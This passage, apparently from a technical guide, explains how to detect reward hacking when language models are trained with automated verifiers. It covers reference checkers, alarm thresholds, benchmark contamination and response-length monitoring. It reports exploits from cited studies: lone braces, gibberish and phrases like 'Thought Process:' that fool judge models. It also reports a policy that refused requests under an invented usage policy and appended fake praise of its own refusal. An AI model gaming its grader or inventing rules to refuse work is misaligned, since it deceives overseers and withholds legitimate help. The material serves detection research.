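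The training reward is 0.50 and the reference checker's reward is 0.53, so the reward gap (training minus reference) is −0.03. Only the training verifier accepts 2% of all responses, which is the disagreement rate. If the reference checker is right, the hacked share is 20 of the 500 responses that the training verifier accepts, or 4%.

The reward gap subtracts one kind of disagreement from the other, so the two can cancel. If an exploit raises the count of 20 to 50, the gap becomes zero, and the two reward curves meet just as the run starts to go wrong. This is a risk with rule-based training verifiers because they reject many correct answers. The alarm should therefore be based on the disagreement rate, and the gap is better used as a summary for a plot.

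Scoring the same responses with both checkers also makes the comparison less noisy. If each checker scores a separate sample of 1,000 responses and the average reward is near 0.5, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2.2 points. If both score the same 1,000 responses and disagree on 2% of them, the standard error of the disagreement rate is 0.44 points, a fifth as much.

### Choosing the reference checker

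A rule-based reference checker takes very little compute to run, and persuasive text can't change its verdict. However, each correct answer it wrongly rejects counts as a disagreement if the training verifier accepts that answer. Suppose the policy is right half the time, the rules reject 14% of the correct answers, as in the test by Huang and colleagues, and a model-based training verifier accepts them all. These rejections alone produce a 7% disagreement rate before any exploit exists, and that rate tends to rise in a healthy run as the policy improves.

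A large language model copes better with varied formats. It needs one call per response, though, and it can accept worthless answers itself.

A mixed reference checker runs the rules first and sends the large model only the responses that the rules don't confirm. In the example above, the training verifier accepts 500 of 1,000 responses, and the rules confirm 430 of those 500. Answers that pass the rules are almost always right, so the large model needs to grade only the remaining 70 responses per check.

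Some training verifiers combine rules with a small model that judges only the responses the rules reject, as in the main runs of Huang and colleagues. The log can then record how many responses the model accepted on its own. This count requires no reference checker, and it includes every response that gets accepted by exploiting the model. It also rises when the policy writes more correct answers in odd formats, so a rise is a reason to rescore those responses but not yet to stop the run.

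If the training checker consists only of rules, a checker with stricter rules can still serve as the reference. For example, an exact comparison of integers would reject 12001 when the correct answer is 12000, while the training checker accepts it because of its tolerance.

### Choosing the responses

Saved training responses require no extra generation, and they are the ones that the updates reinforced. An auditor can instead generate new responses from saved checkpoints, even after the run has finished. Responses to problems outside the training set test whether the policy's ability or its exploit carries over to new problems.

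It is more efficient to rescore mainly accepted responses, because only they can be false positives. If the verifier accepts half of all responses, rescoring 1,000 accepted ones gives as much information about the hacked share as rescoring 2,000 drawn at random. A smaller sample of rejected responses can still show whether the policy is learning to avoid unfair rejections.

The sample should overrepresent hard problems, because the exploits in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues took hold only there. If a tenth of the problems are hard and an exploit accounts for 20% of the responses to them, it adds 2 percentage points to the disagreement rate over all problems and 20 points to the rate on the hard ones.

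The reference checker's reward curve is harder to interpret than the disagreement between the two checkers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. The verifiers were language models that saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. In one pairing of policy and verifier, the true accuracy of responses sampled during training rose from 24% to 39%. When the policy always chose its most likely next word, its accuracy on held-out problems did not improve, but the verifier's acceptance of those answers rose from 57% to 91%. Checks on four pairings traced most of these rises in sampled accuracy to less random sampling, meaning that the policy more often gave the answers it already favoured.

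A flat curve does not prove an exploit either. Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, and the smaller policy still made no detectable gain within 150 steps.

### Setting the alarm

If the disagreement rate is normally 2%, a sample of 1,000 responses contains 20 disagreements on average. The standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 points

A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard errors above the baseline, which is 3.3% here. Under a normal approximation, a healthy run crosses this limit in 0.135% of checks. Over 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^100, or about 13%.

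The true figure is higher, because counts of rare events have a longer upper tail than the normal curve. The binomial distribution gives a 0.24% chance of 34 or more disagreements in one check, and a 22% chance of at least one such result over 100 checks. The next table compares some stricter rules. The last column shows how often each would catch, within two checks, a rise in the disagreement rate to 4%.

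| Alarm rule, 1,000 responses per check | False alarm in 100 checks | Catches 4% within two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 34 or more disagreements | 22% | 98% |
| 37 or more | 4% | 92% |
| 39 or more | 0.9% | 83% |
| 30 or more in two checks running | 4% | 92% |

A limit of 37 performs about as well as the rule requiring two checks in a row. The two-check rule is still preferable if single checks sometimes go wrong for reasons unrelated to exploits, such as an outage of the reference model. An exploit that spreads as fast as those in the previous experiments will quickly exceed any of these limits. At a disagreement rate of 5%, a single check catches it about 95% of the time even with a limit of 39.

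The skew gets worse at lower baselines. With a baseline of 0.3%, the three-error limit is nine disagreements, and a healthy run has about a 30% chance of reaching it at least once in 100 checks. For a good reference checker, the binomial distribution therefore gives a better limit than the standard error does.

These figures assume that the baseline is known exactly, but an estimate from one check of 1,000 responses could easily be off by half a point. Rescoring 10,000 responses from the starting policy before the first update, when no exploit has had time to spread, reduces the standard error of the baseline to 0.14 points.

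They also assume independent responses. Eight responses to the same problem tend to share a verdict, for example because the stored answer to that problem is wrong. If the correlation between responses to one problem is ρ and the sample has *m* responses per problem, then *n* responses carry the information of only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With eight responses per problem and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 responses count as 323, and the three-error limit rises from 3.3% to 4.3%. One response per problem avoids this. A run with 32 problems per step needs 32 steps to supply 1,000 different problems, so a small run has to choose between a precise alarm and a fast one.

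### A rescored run on competition mathematics

Huang and colleagues used this method to find exploits of their fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. They trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics dataset DeepScaleR, with 1,024 problems per step and eight responses per problem. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,000 training problems, generated responses, and used scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference.

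The two rewards stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the training reward surged, while the reward from GPT-4o did not rise with it and fell steeply towards the end of the run. Accuracy on mathematics tests also collapsed. The best checkpoint showed little sign of this, averaging 55.6 points on six tests, slightly more than the 55.0 of a run with rules alone.

Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as a lone brace, or a long string of gibberish. On one problem where the correct answer was 0.3, the verifier accepted a brace, writing that it stood for the set {0.3} and that a set with one element equals the element. In a gibberish example, the verifier copied out the string and declared it equivalent to the correct answer.

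On a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, the rewards separated at step 400, and the best checkpoint scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 with rules alone. On general science questions, they separated at about step 200, and the gap reached roughly 0.2. With the same verifier and base model, the alarm came at quite different times on the three sets of problems.

The method also gave no false alarms. The two rewards remained close with rules alone and with the small verifier model before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues then trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier, as the model component. The training reward and the GPT-4o reward were 0.4326 and 0.4315 at step 50, and 0.5555 and 0.5527 at step 550. The gap was at most 0.004 at every reported checkpoint, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose to 21.7%.

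This is good evidence that rescoring works on crude exploits, but limited evidence beyond that. Only one run of the discriminative verifier is reported, on one dataset. The runs lasted only several hundred steps, and a brace or a page of gibberish is about the easiest output for GPT-4o to reject.

### Plateau and collapse

GPT-4o can be wrong, so it is also useful to compare the curves using an exact reference checker. In the decimal-sum runs of Egashira and colleagues, the flawed verifier set the reward for 256 responses at every step, and an exact checker scored the same responses. The policies saw each problem only once, so memorised answers could not inflate either curve.

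After training, the researchers tested each policy on 500 new problems:

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

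With random errors, the true reward lags behind a clean run's but ends close to it. The false-positive rate, here the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, stays at 20% throughout.

In a plateau, the true reward rises for a while and then levels off too low. With the verifier that accepts near misses, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, and learning then stalled. The training reward stays close to 1 while the true reward stays between about 0.5 and 0.7, so the gap is wide but steady. A monitor that compares each check only with the previous one would stop raising alerts after step 50, so each check has to be compared with the starting policy.

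In a collapse, the training reward also approaches 1, but the true reward falls, almost to zero in the "python" case. The training curve looks much the same as in a plateau, so only the true reward curve shows which is happening. For each flaw, three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a 32-billion-parameter policy trained for 250 steps.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes a less severe case, in which the flawed verifier's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 over 150 steps. With 96 test cases, the 0.06 drop in the exact score might be mistaken for noise, but the 0.27 gap between the two scores could not.

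The disagreement rate and the false-positive rate can tell different stories about the same exploit. Since

disagreement rate = false-positive rate × share of wrong responses

the disagreement rate shrinks as the policy gets better, even if every wrong answer still passes. A policy that starts each response with "Certainly!" and then gets 90% of its sums right has a disagreement rate of only 10%, although the verifier no longer checks anything. It is worth logging both.

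### Why a low starting rate is no assurance

The "python" flaw, which ruined both policies in the table above, accepted few responses at first because the base models rarely wrote the word. Egashira and colleagues also tried this flaw with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training. The false-positive rate therefore stayed at zero, and the run looked like one with a perfect verifier.

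To find out what decides the outcome, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that the OLMo policy already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. For each phrase they ran a training run in which the verifier accepted any response containing it. Before training they also calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average GRPO advantage that responses with the phrase would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if the phrase tends to appear in correct responses. Four of the runs ended as follows:

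| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

"Add the first" and "let me verify" began at almost the same frequency, but one run plateaued and the other ended near the level of a clean run. In the "reason step by" run, the policy learned to repeat the prompt's instructions and never answered the question. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage is dangerous when it is common. A rarer one tends to die out because the reward for real solutions works against it.

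The starting rate can be informative in some settings. In Wang's experiments, the verifiers that were better at separating right from wrong solutions at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings and a wide margin of error (−0.94 to −0.14). The results may differ from Egashira's because Wang's verifiers were broadly vulnerable to plausible but wrong solutions, while Egashira's had one planted flaw. Even so, the share of the smaller policy's wrong answers that Wang's best verifier accepted rose from 16% to 47% within 150 steps.

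A typical wrong answer that passed in Wang's runs looked like a genuine attempt. In one, the policy correctly found that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31. A detector for braces or missing working would miss such a response, but any comparison with the correct answer, 41, would catch it.

### Counting newly accepted errors

The disagreement rate averages over everything the policy does, so a new exploit has to become more common before it noticeably changes the rate. Looking only at what the verifier has recently begun to accept shows more directly what training is currently teaching. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to count this.

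Their policies answered medical and scientific questions, and a language model graded each answer against a list of weighted criteria. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. The researchers looked for criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the reference rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

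The reference was a panel of three large models from different companies. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it, so the result is a cautious estimate. The panel can still make mistakes, as its members agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

When the policy was trained with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini), the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger verifier (GPT-OSS-120B), it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical answers, were consistent with the panel's. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger verifier kept improving.

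The same count works in mathematics with a fixed set of problems. Say the policy answers 1,000 problems at each check, and the number of answers the verifier accepts rises from 400 to 430 because it newly accepts answers to 60 problems and no longer accepts answers to 30 others. If the reference checker rejects 24 of the 60 newly accepted answers, the exploitation rate is 40%. Those 24 errors would change the disagreement rate over all 1,000 problems by at most 2.4 percentage points.

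The smaller denominator also makes the rate noisier. With 60 new answers, the standard error is about six points, so it usually takes several checks to establish a trend. The starting level is also misleading, because when the policy samples its answers at random, some problems enter and leave the accepted set by luck, and the verifier's mistakes are overrepresented among the newly accepted answers. That may be why the weak verifier's rate was already 39% at the first measurement. The alarm should therefore depend on a rise in the rate, not on its level.

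Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no panel. They had the policy write answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. The signal tracked the panel's scores closely within each run (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. Mathematics problems come with a single correct answer instead of a list of criteria, so the method would need adapting and may not work as well.

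### When the reference checker is wrong

An alarm depends on the reference checker's own errors as well as on the policy's. As before, the training verifier's acceptance rate splits into a correct part *c* and a hacked part *h*. Let *r* be the fraction of the correct ones that the reference checker rejects, and *m* the fraction of the hacked ones that it also accepts. Then

disagreement rate = h(1 − m) + c × r

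A rise in *r* can set off the alarm when there is no exploit, and a high *m* can hide an exploit. Suppose *c* is 50% and *r* is 4%, which gives the earlier 2% baseline. If a change in formatting doubles *r*, the disagreement rate reaches 4% and the alarm sounds in a healthy run. If an exploit spreads to 20% of all responses but the reference checker accepts 95% of those, the rate rises by one point, to 3%, and most checks stay below the limit.

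Formatting does change during training. In Wang's runs, the reference read the number after a marker of four hash signs, or the last number in the response if the marker was missing. In one pairing, the policy used the marker in at least 73% of its responses during the first 50 steps and in at most 2% during the next 50. Wang checked 300 responses that the verifier had accepted and the reference had rejected, all from runs where the format had drifted. The reference had misread a correct answer in 17 of them (5.7%), and 12 of those 17 came from one pairing with the strongest verifier.

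Two language models can also make the same mistakes, even if they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same formula used for responses that share a problem, nine models provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost always have been right. On this evidence, adding more language models to the reference does little, and no number of them would provide more than about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation may differ in mathematics, where answers are more definite than in questions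 about sentence meaning.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between their two verifiers. The weaker one gave about seven times as many false credits as the stronger, but the mix of mistakes was almost identical. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement. In mathematics, an example might be a response that gives one root when the problem asks for both.

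The failure is more serious when the exploit also works on the reference checker. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on open-ended requests, such as essays, for up to 1,200 steps. Small models set the reward, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b served as the reference. When the small models gave a score directly, the training reward rose towards its maximum while the reference score fell, as expected.

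When the small models reasoned before scoring, both curves climbed, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judging by the gap, this run looked better. But the researchers read more than 100 responses from one such policy and found that it refused the requests, invented a usage policy that forbade them, and added a fake assessment praising the refusal. They rewrote the reference model's prompt several times and added rules against this trick, but that didn't solve the problem. Another model, GPT-4.1, preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

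The small reasoning models had learned by imitating the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues skipped this step, the reference score no longer rose with the training reward and the gap was visible again. This suggests that imitation passed on the weaknesses of the reference, although the models trained without it were also a little less accurate. A model whose reasoning went into the training verifier is therefore a poor reference.

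Sharing only verdicts seems to be less harmful. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier on examples selected using GPT-4o's verdicts, and GPT-4o still exposed exploits of that verifier.

To estimate *m*, we can give the reference checker the worthless answers that the training verifier accepted in the audit before the run, and count how many it accepts too. This measures *m* only for exploits that someone has thought of. Agreement with people on ordinary responses does not measure *m*. In a study by Huang and colleagues, two annotators checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 responses and agreed with it almost completely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those responses came from models that had not trained against the verifier, so they contained few, if any, exploits.

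Mathematics allows a partial solution that essay grading does not. For problems with an integer answer, a short program can require a single integer in the final box and compare it exactly with the correct one. The test rejects wrong integers, braces and fake assessments, so *m* is close to zero as long as the stored answers are right. A team can run it on just the integer problems in a mixed training set. This subset will reveal exploits that work on any problem, such as a lone brace, but not those that depend on units or algebraic expressions.

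## Why rising held-out accuracy does not clear a run

Most teams track both the reward and held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on problems that the run does not train on. A rise in both does not show that the verifier is working, because a policy can get better at mathematics and at fooling its verifier in the same run. Held-out accuracy can then reflect the improvement in mathematics without revealing the exploit.

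### A worked example

Suppose 90% of the training problems have integer answers, which the verifier checks correctly. Over some stretch of training, the policy's accuracy on them rises from 40% to 46%. The other 10% ask for expressions or intervals, and the policy finds an exploit that works on them. The verifier's acceptance rate on those problems rises from 30% to 90%, while true accuracy falls from 30% to 5%.

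| Problems | Accepted, before | Accepted, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer answers (90%) | 40% | 46% | 40% | 46% |
| Other answers (10%) | 30% | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| All | 39.0% | 50.4% | 39.0% | 41.9% |

The training reward rises by 11.4 points and true accuracy by 2.9. Accuracy on a benchmark with only integer answers rises by 6 points. That gain is real, but it does not reveal that 17% of the accepted responses are now wrong. If non-integer answers made up 20% of the training set, true accuracy over the whole set would fall slightly, and accuracy on the integer benchmark would still rise by 6 points.

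Many benchmarks have only integer answers. Every answer in the AIME, an American school competition that researchers often use to test reasoning models, is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a policy learned to exploit a checker that accepts 12001 for 12000, its AIME score would not reveal the exploit, because the AIME's answers are too small to trigger that error.

Learning and exploitation also overlap in time. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak verifier, the verifier was crediting errors well before the score on the outside benchmark peaked, so anyone who judged the run by its peak score would have missed the exploitation.

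### When the training verifier also scores the benchmark

Training software often computes benchmark accuracy with the same function that computes the reward. An exploit that works on any problem then raises both curves, because the verifier makes the same errors on held-out problems. In the worked example, a benchmark with the same mix of problems as the training set would rise by 11.4 points, exactly as much as the reward, and look like perfect generalisation. Something similar happened in Wang's experiments, where the verifier accepted a larger share of answers to held-out problems but accuracy did not improve.

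The same caution applies to strict verifiers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. Average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. The same verifier produced both the held-out score and the training reward, and the paper concludes that such rewards do not by themselves show that the model has become better at verification.

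Answer format can also change the score. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of answer extraction alone shifts scores on the MATH dataset by up to 10 points. A policy that learns to put its answer where the extraction program looks can gain benchmark points without solving anything new. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found signs of a related effect in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training tended to raise the model's pass rate more on problems where the untrained model more often failed to finish with a boxed answer (a correlation of 0.26). Finishing is a useful skill, but this kind of gain can hide a loss in mathematical ability on other problems when scores are averaged.

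### Benchmark problems in the pretraining data

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 24.1 points with rewards for matching an incorrect label, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. A check that relied on rising MATH-500 accuracy would therefore have cleared a run trained on random rewards.

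With random rewards, the advantages average out to zero, so the policy should not drift in any particular direction. However, GRPO caps how far one update can change a token's probability. Shao and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to this cap, which leaves a small net push towards what the policy already prefers. In Qwen2.5-Math, training raised the share of responses that reason in code without running it from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often did not improve accuracy in Llama and OLMo models.

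Researchers disagree about what the gains in Qwen mean. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the starting scores were too low because of how the base models were evaluated. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. The base versions of Qwen2.5 do much worse when the problem comes in the official chat template, a dialogue format absent from their pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from random rewards only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level the base model reaches without the template.

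Their main explanation is contamination, meaning that the pretraining data contained the benchmark's problems. To test for it, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example with an even shorter prompt, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a Qwen model completed the question, which asks for how many n 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. On a newer test, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, Qwen's exact-completion rate was zero.

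Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on long arithmetic expressions generated from random numbers and operators, which could not have leaked. Correct rewards steadily raised accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly reduced the model's ability.

This is strong evidence of contamination in MATH-500, but less conclusive about why random rewards work. The partial-prompt test has false positives and false negatives, which *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines. Some false positives occur because the end of a problem is easy to guess. In Wu's results, Llama was given 80% of each problem and completed 17.8% of MATH-500 exactly, but also 5% of LiveMathBench, whose problems it is unlikely to have memorised. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) also cites a finding that random rewards help some checkpoints and not others, even on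 synthetic problems. And a model can draw on its pretraining without reciting anything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes remembering an answer from knowing how to answer, and counts applying a familiar procedure to a new problem as generalisation.

Whichever explanation is right, accuracy on a familiar benchmark can rise by 20 points under a reward that carries no information about correctness, so such a rise does not show that a run is free of exploits.

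A control run with random rewards does not fully solve this problem. *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) proves that subtracting the control's accuracy from the real run's gives a biased estimate of what the reward contributed, because the difference also includes gains from the policy settling on the answer it already gives most often.

Contamination also affects newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a probe of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a music-harmony task. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning and had it list its instructions. The model named four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but the task text never mentions.

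### Losses inside a rising average

Accuracy is an average over problems, so gains on some can hide losses on others. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems under a training method that uses no answer key. The policy answers each problem 64 times, and training rewards the most common answer. When that answer is wrong, it still earns the full reward, much as an exploit would.

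In a run with Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, yet 53.8% of the problems became what Lin and colleagues call degraded, meaning that the policy could initially solve them and then got worse at them. Only 0.2% counted as newly learned. Most of the rise came from problems that the policy went from solving often to solving almost every time. The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of responses while the majority answer was still changing, and in 3.3% once the majority answer had settled.

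The policy must still have solved some of the 53.8% of problems that degraded part of the time, because the other 46.2% could not have produced an average of 52.1% on their own. The share of problems that degraded also depended heavily on the model. It was 13.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% with Qwen3-4B.

Success rates on some problems normally fall during training, even when the verifier is sound. In a GRPO run described in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), the average success rate on 1,495 grade-school word problems rose from 65.5% to 79.8%. But 53% of the problems had success rates that reversed direction at least once, counting only movements of 12.5 points or more.

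GRPO's group scoring helps to explain this. A problem that the policy always solves no longer contributes to the update, so nothing preserves the policy's ability to solve it while updates for other problems change the shared parameters. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this forgetting in a model that reads images and text. The model's accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while its forgetting of previously solved problems kept growing. The policy had partly regressed in 269 of 1,275 reviews of problems it had mastered.

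Lost problems alone are therefore not a reason for alarm. Losses from ordinary forgetting should be spread fairly widely, while losses from an exploit should fall mainly on the kinds of problem where the verifier is weak.

### What held-out accuracy does show

A large fall in held-out accuracy is strong evidence of trouble. Gupta and Joshi list a run in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned from a model that scores reasoning steps, and the policy's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a single harmful example for 58 steps fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC problems, which come from an easier competition than the AIME. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was near zero throughout, and a benchmark that the policy cannot solve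 can't reveal a decline because accuracy on it has no room to fall.

Held-out accuracy can also fall for reasons other than an exploit. Too high a learning rate can damage the policy, and the score on a small benchmark can drop by chance. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

Steady or rising accuracy can also be the correct reading of a run with a faulty verifier, because some false positives do no measurable harm. The best evidence comes from code, where a set of tests plays the part of the verifier. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. Half the runs earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. The other half had to pass a separate and much larger set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same,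 and Zhang fixed the main comparison and its 1.5-point margin before collecting the data. (This is the programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe as harmless.)

The runs with few tests received 8.37 points more training reward than the other runs. They ended 0.20 points behind on 292 held-out tasks, all scored with the larger test set, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points behind to 0.42 ahead. Both groups improved on the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on one set of held-out tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the other.

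About 15% of the rewarded responses in the leaky runs failed the larger test set. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these failures and found that 48% were wrong, while most of the rest had failed because of faults in the extra tests or similar problems. In 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded response, every rewarded response was a false positive, so training reinforced only code that failed the larger test set.

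Even so, the share of false positives did not grow. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the 55 wrong programs in the largest cluster were all different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. Runs with two other small models gave similar results. The share still did not grow when Zhang extended their training to 800 steps, although the test for one of them was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

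Held-out accuracy correctly indicated that the policies in these runs had lost nothing measurable, but it was nearly identical in both groups, so it could not have revealed which group was earning reward for broken code. The checker's errors here were gaps in the tests of particular tasks. A lone brace that passes on most problems is more likely to spread, since Li and colleagues found that wrong answers do so when they work across many problems. Zhang's results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, so they do not show that a larger policy or a longer run would be as safe.

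### Building a more informative held-out set

The held-out problems should match the training problems in answer type, difficulty and source. The simplest way to ensure this is to set aside part of the training pool before the run. Accuracy should then be reported separately for each answer type. Suppose the benchmark in the worked example has 500 problems, 50 of them with non-integer answers. Overall accuracy rises by 2.9 points, which is less than the standard error of the change (3.1 points, if we treat the two scores as independent). Accuracy on the 50 problems falls by 25 points, about 3.5 times its standard error of 7.2. Even a set this small shows the exploit, and adding more problems of the types the verifier handles badly would help catch a milder one.

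The audit of the verifier before the run can determine which types to separate, and it is important to choose them in advance. Zhang split 128 of the held-out tasks after seeing the data, according to whether the original tests had let wrong code through in an audit of the untrained model. The runs with few tests ended 1.6 points behind on the 47 tasks where wrong code had passed, and 0.03 points behind on the other 81. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap on those 47, and the gap reversed with another model.

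To limit contamination, some of the problems should be newer than all of the model's training data, including the fine-tuning data, which may be newer than the pretraining data. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) used the 2026 AIME and two recent editions of HMMT, another competition, all released after the model under test. A single competition has few problems, though. At 40% accuracy, 30 problems give a standard error of about 9 points, and sampling many answers to each problem does not make the 30 problems more representative. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* pools older benchmarks, removes every problem whose text matches a problem in any of six training sets, which leaves 1,264, and adds 268 problems from competitions in 2025 and 2026. At 40% accuracy, those 268 give a standard error of 3 points. New arithmetic problems can be generated in any quantity, but they test only arithmetic.

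The grader should not share code or answer extraction with the training verifier. Either the exact integer comparison or the mixed checker described earlier would work. The untrained policy should be tested in the prompt format that suits it best, with the same limit on response length as the trained policy. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several prominent gains shrank or vanished when the evaluation was clean and both models had the same budget. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates the gain that comes from finishing responses from the rest, and a team can do the same by logging the share of responses with no final answer.

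Finally, storing the verdict on every problem at every checkpoint is worthwhile. *RLoop* (2025) arranges such records in two tables, one showing the percentage of problems that each later checkpoint solves but an earlier one did not, and the other showing the percentage that the earlier one solved but the later one no longer does. Two checkpoints with the same accuracy can look very different in these tables.

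Results for single problems are noisy. If a policy solves a problem half the time and answers it eight times at each of two checkpoints, the number of correct answers will differ about 80% of the time, even if the policy has not changed. Grouping newly failed problems by type reduces much of this noise. In the 500-problem benchmark above, the policy initially solves 195 problems, 15 of which have non-integer answers. Suppose it later fails 40 of those 195. If the failures were spread evenly, about three would be among the 15. If the policy fails 12 or 13 of the 15, someone should read its responses to them.

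## Watching length, format and entropy for sudden shifts

Some exploits change the look of responses so much that simple counts on the training log reveal them. Unlike rescoring responses or testing held-out problems, counting doesn't need a second grader. If a policy used to write a page of working and now writes two words, something has gone wrong, even if the reward is still rising. Counting words, boxed answers and repeated phrases takes no extra responses, so a run can do it at every step. The counts don't measure correctness, so they miss exploits whose responses look like honest work.

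### Runs that collapsed into short answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the verifier. During the run, the average response length dropped below 30 tokens and the policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply. Neither happened in a healthy run. When tested on 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:", and 13 phrases of this kind made up 99% of its responses. The verifier accepted about 90% of the responses.

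A reference checker might have missed part of this. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference in their runs. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a yes-or-no verdict, it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 42.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset. Response length can be measured without a model's verdict.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which half the seeds collapsed. They trained a half-billion-parameter policy on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per step and ten seeds. The verifier was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that output only yes or no. They counted a run as collapsed if the verifier accepted at least 200 wrong responses, which happened in five of the ten runs. On grade-school problems, three of ten runs collapsed. Across these 20 runs, 88% of the 13,190 false positives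 were empty responses.

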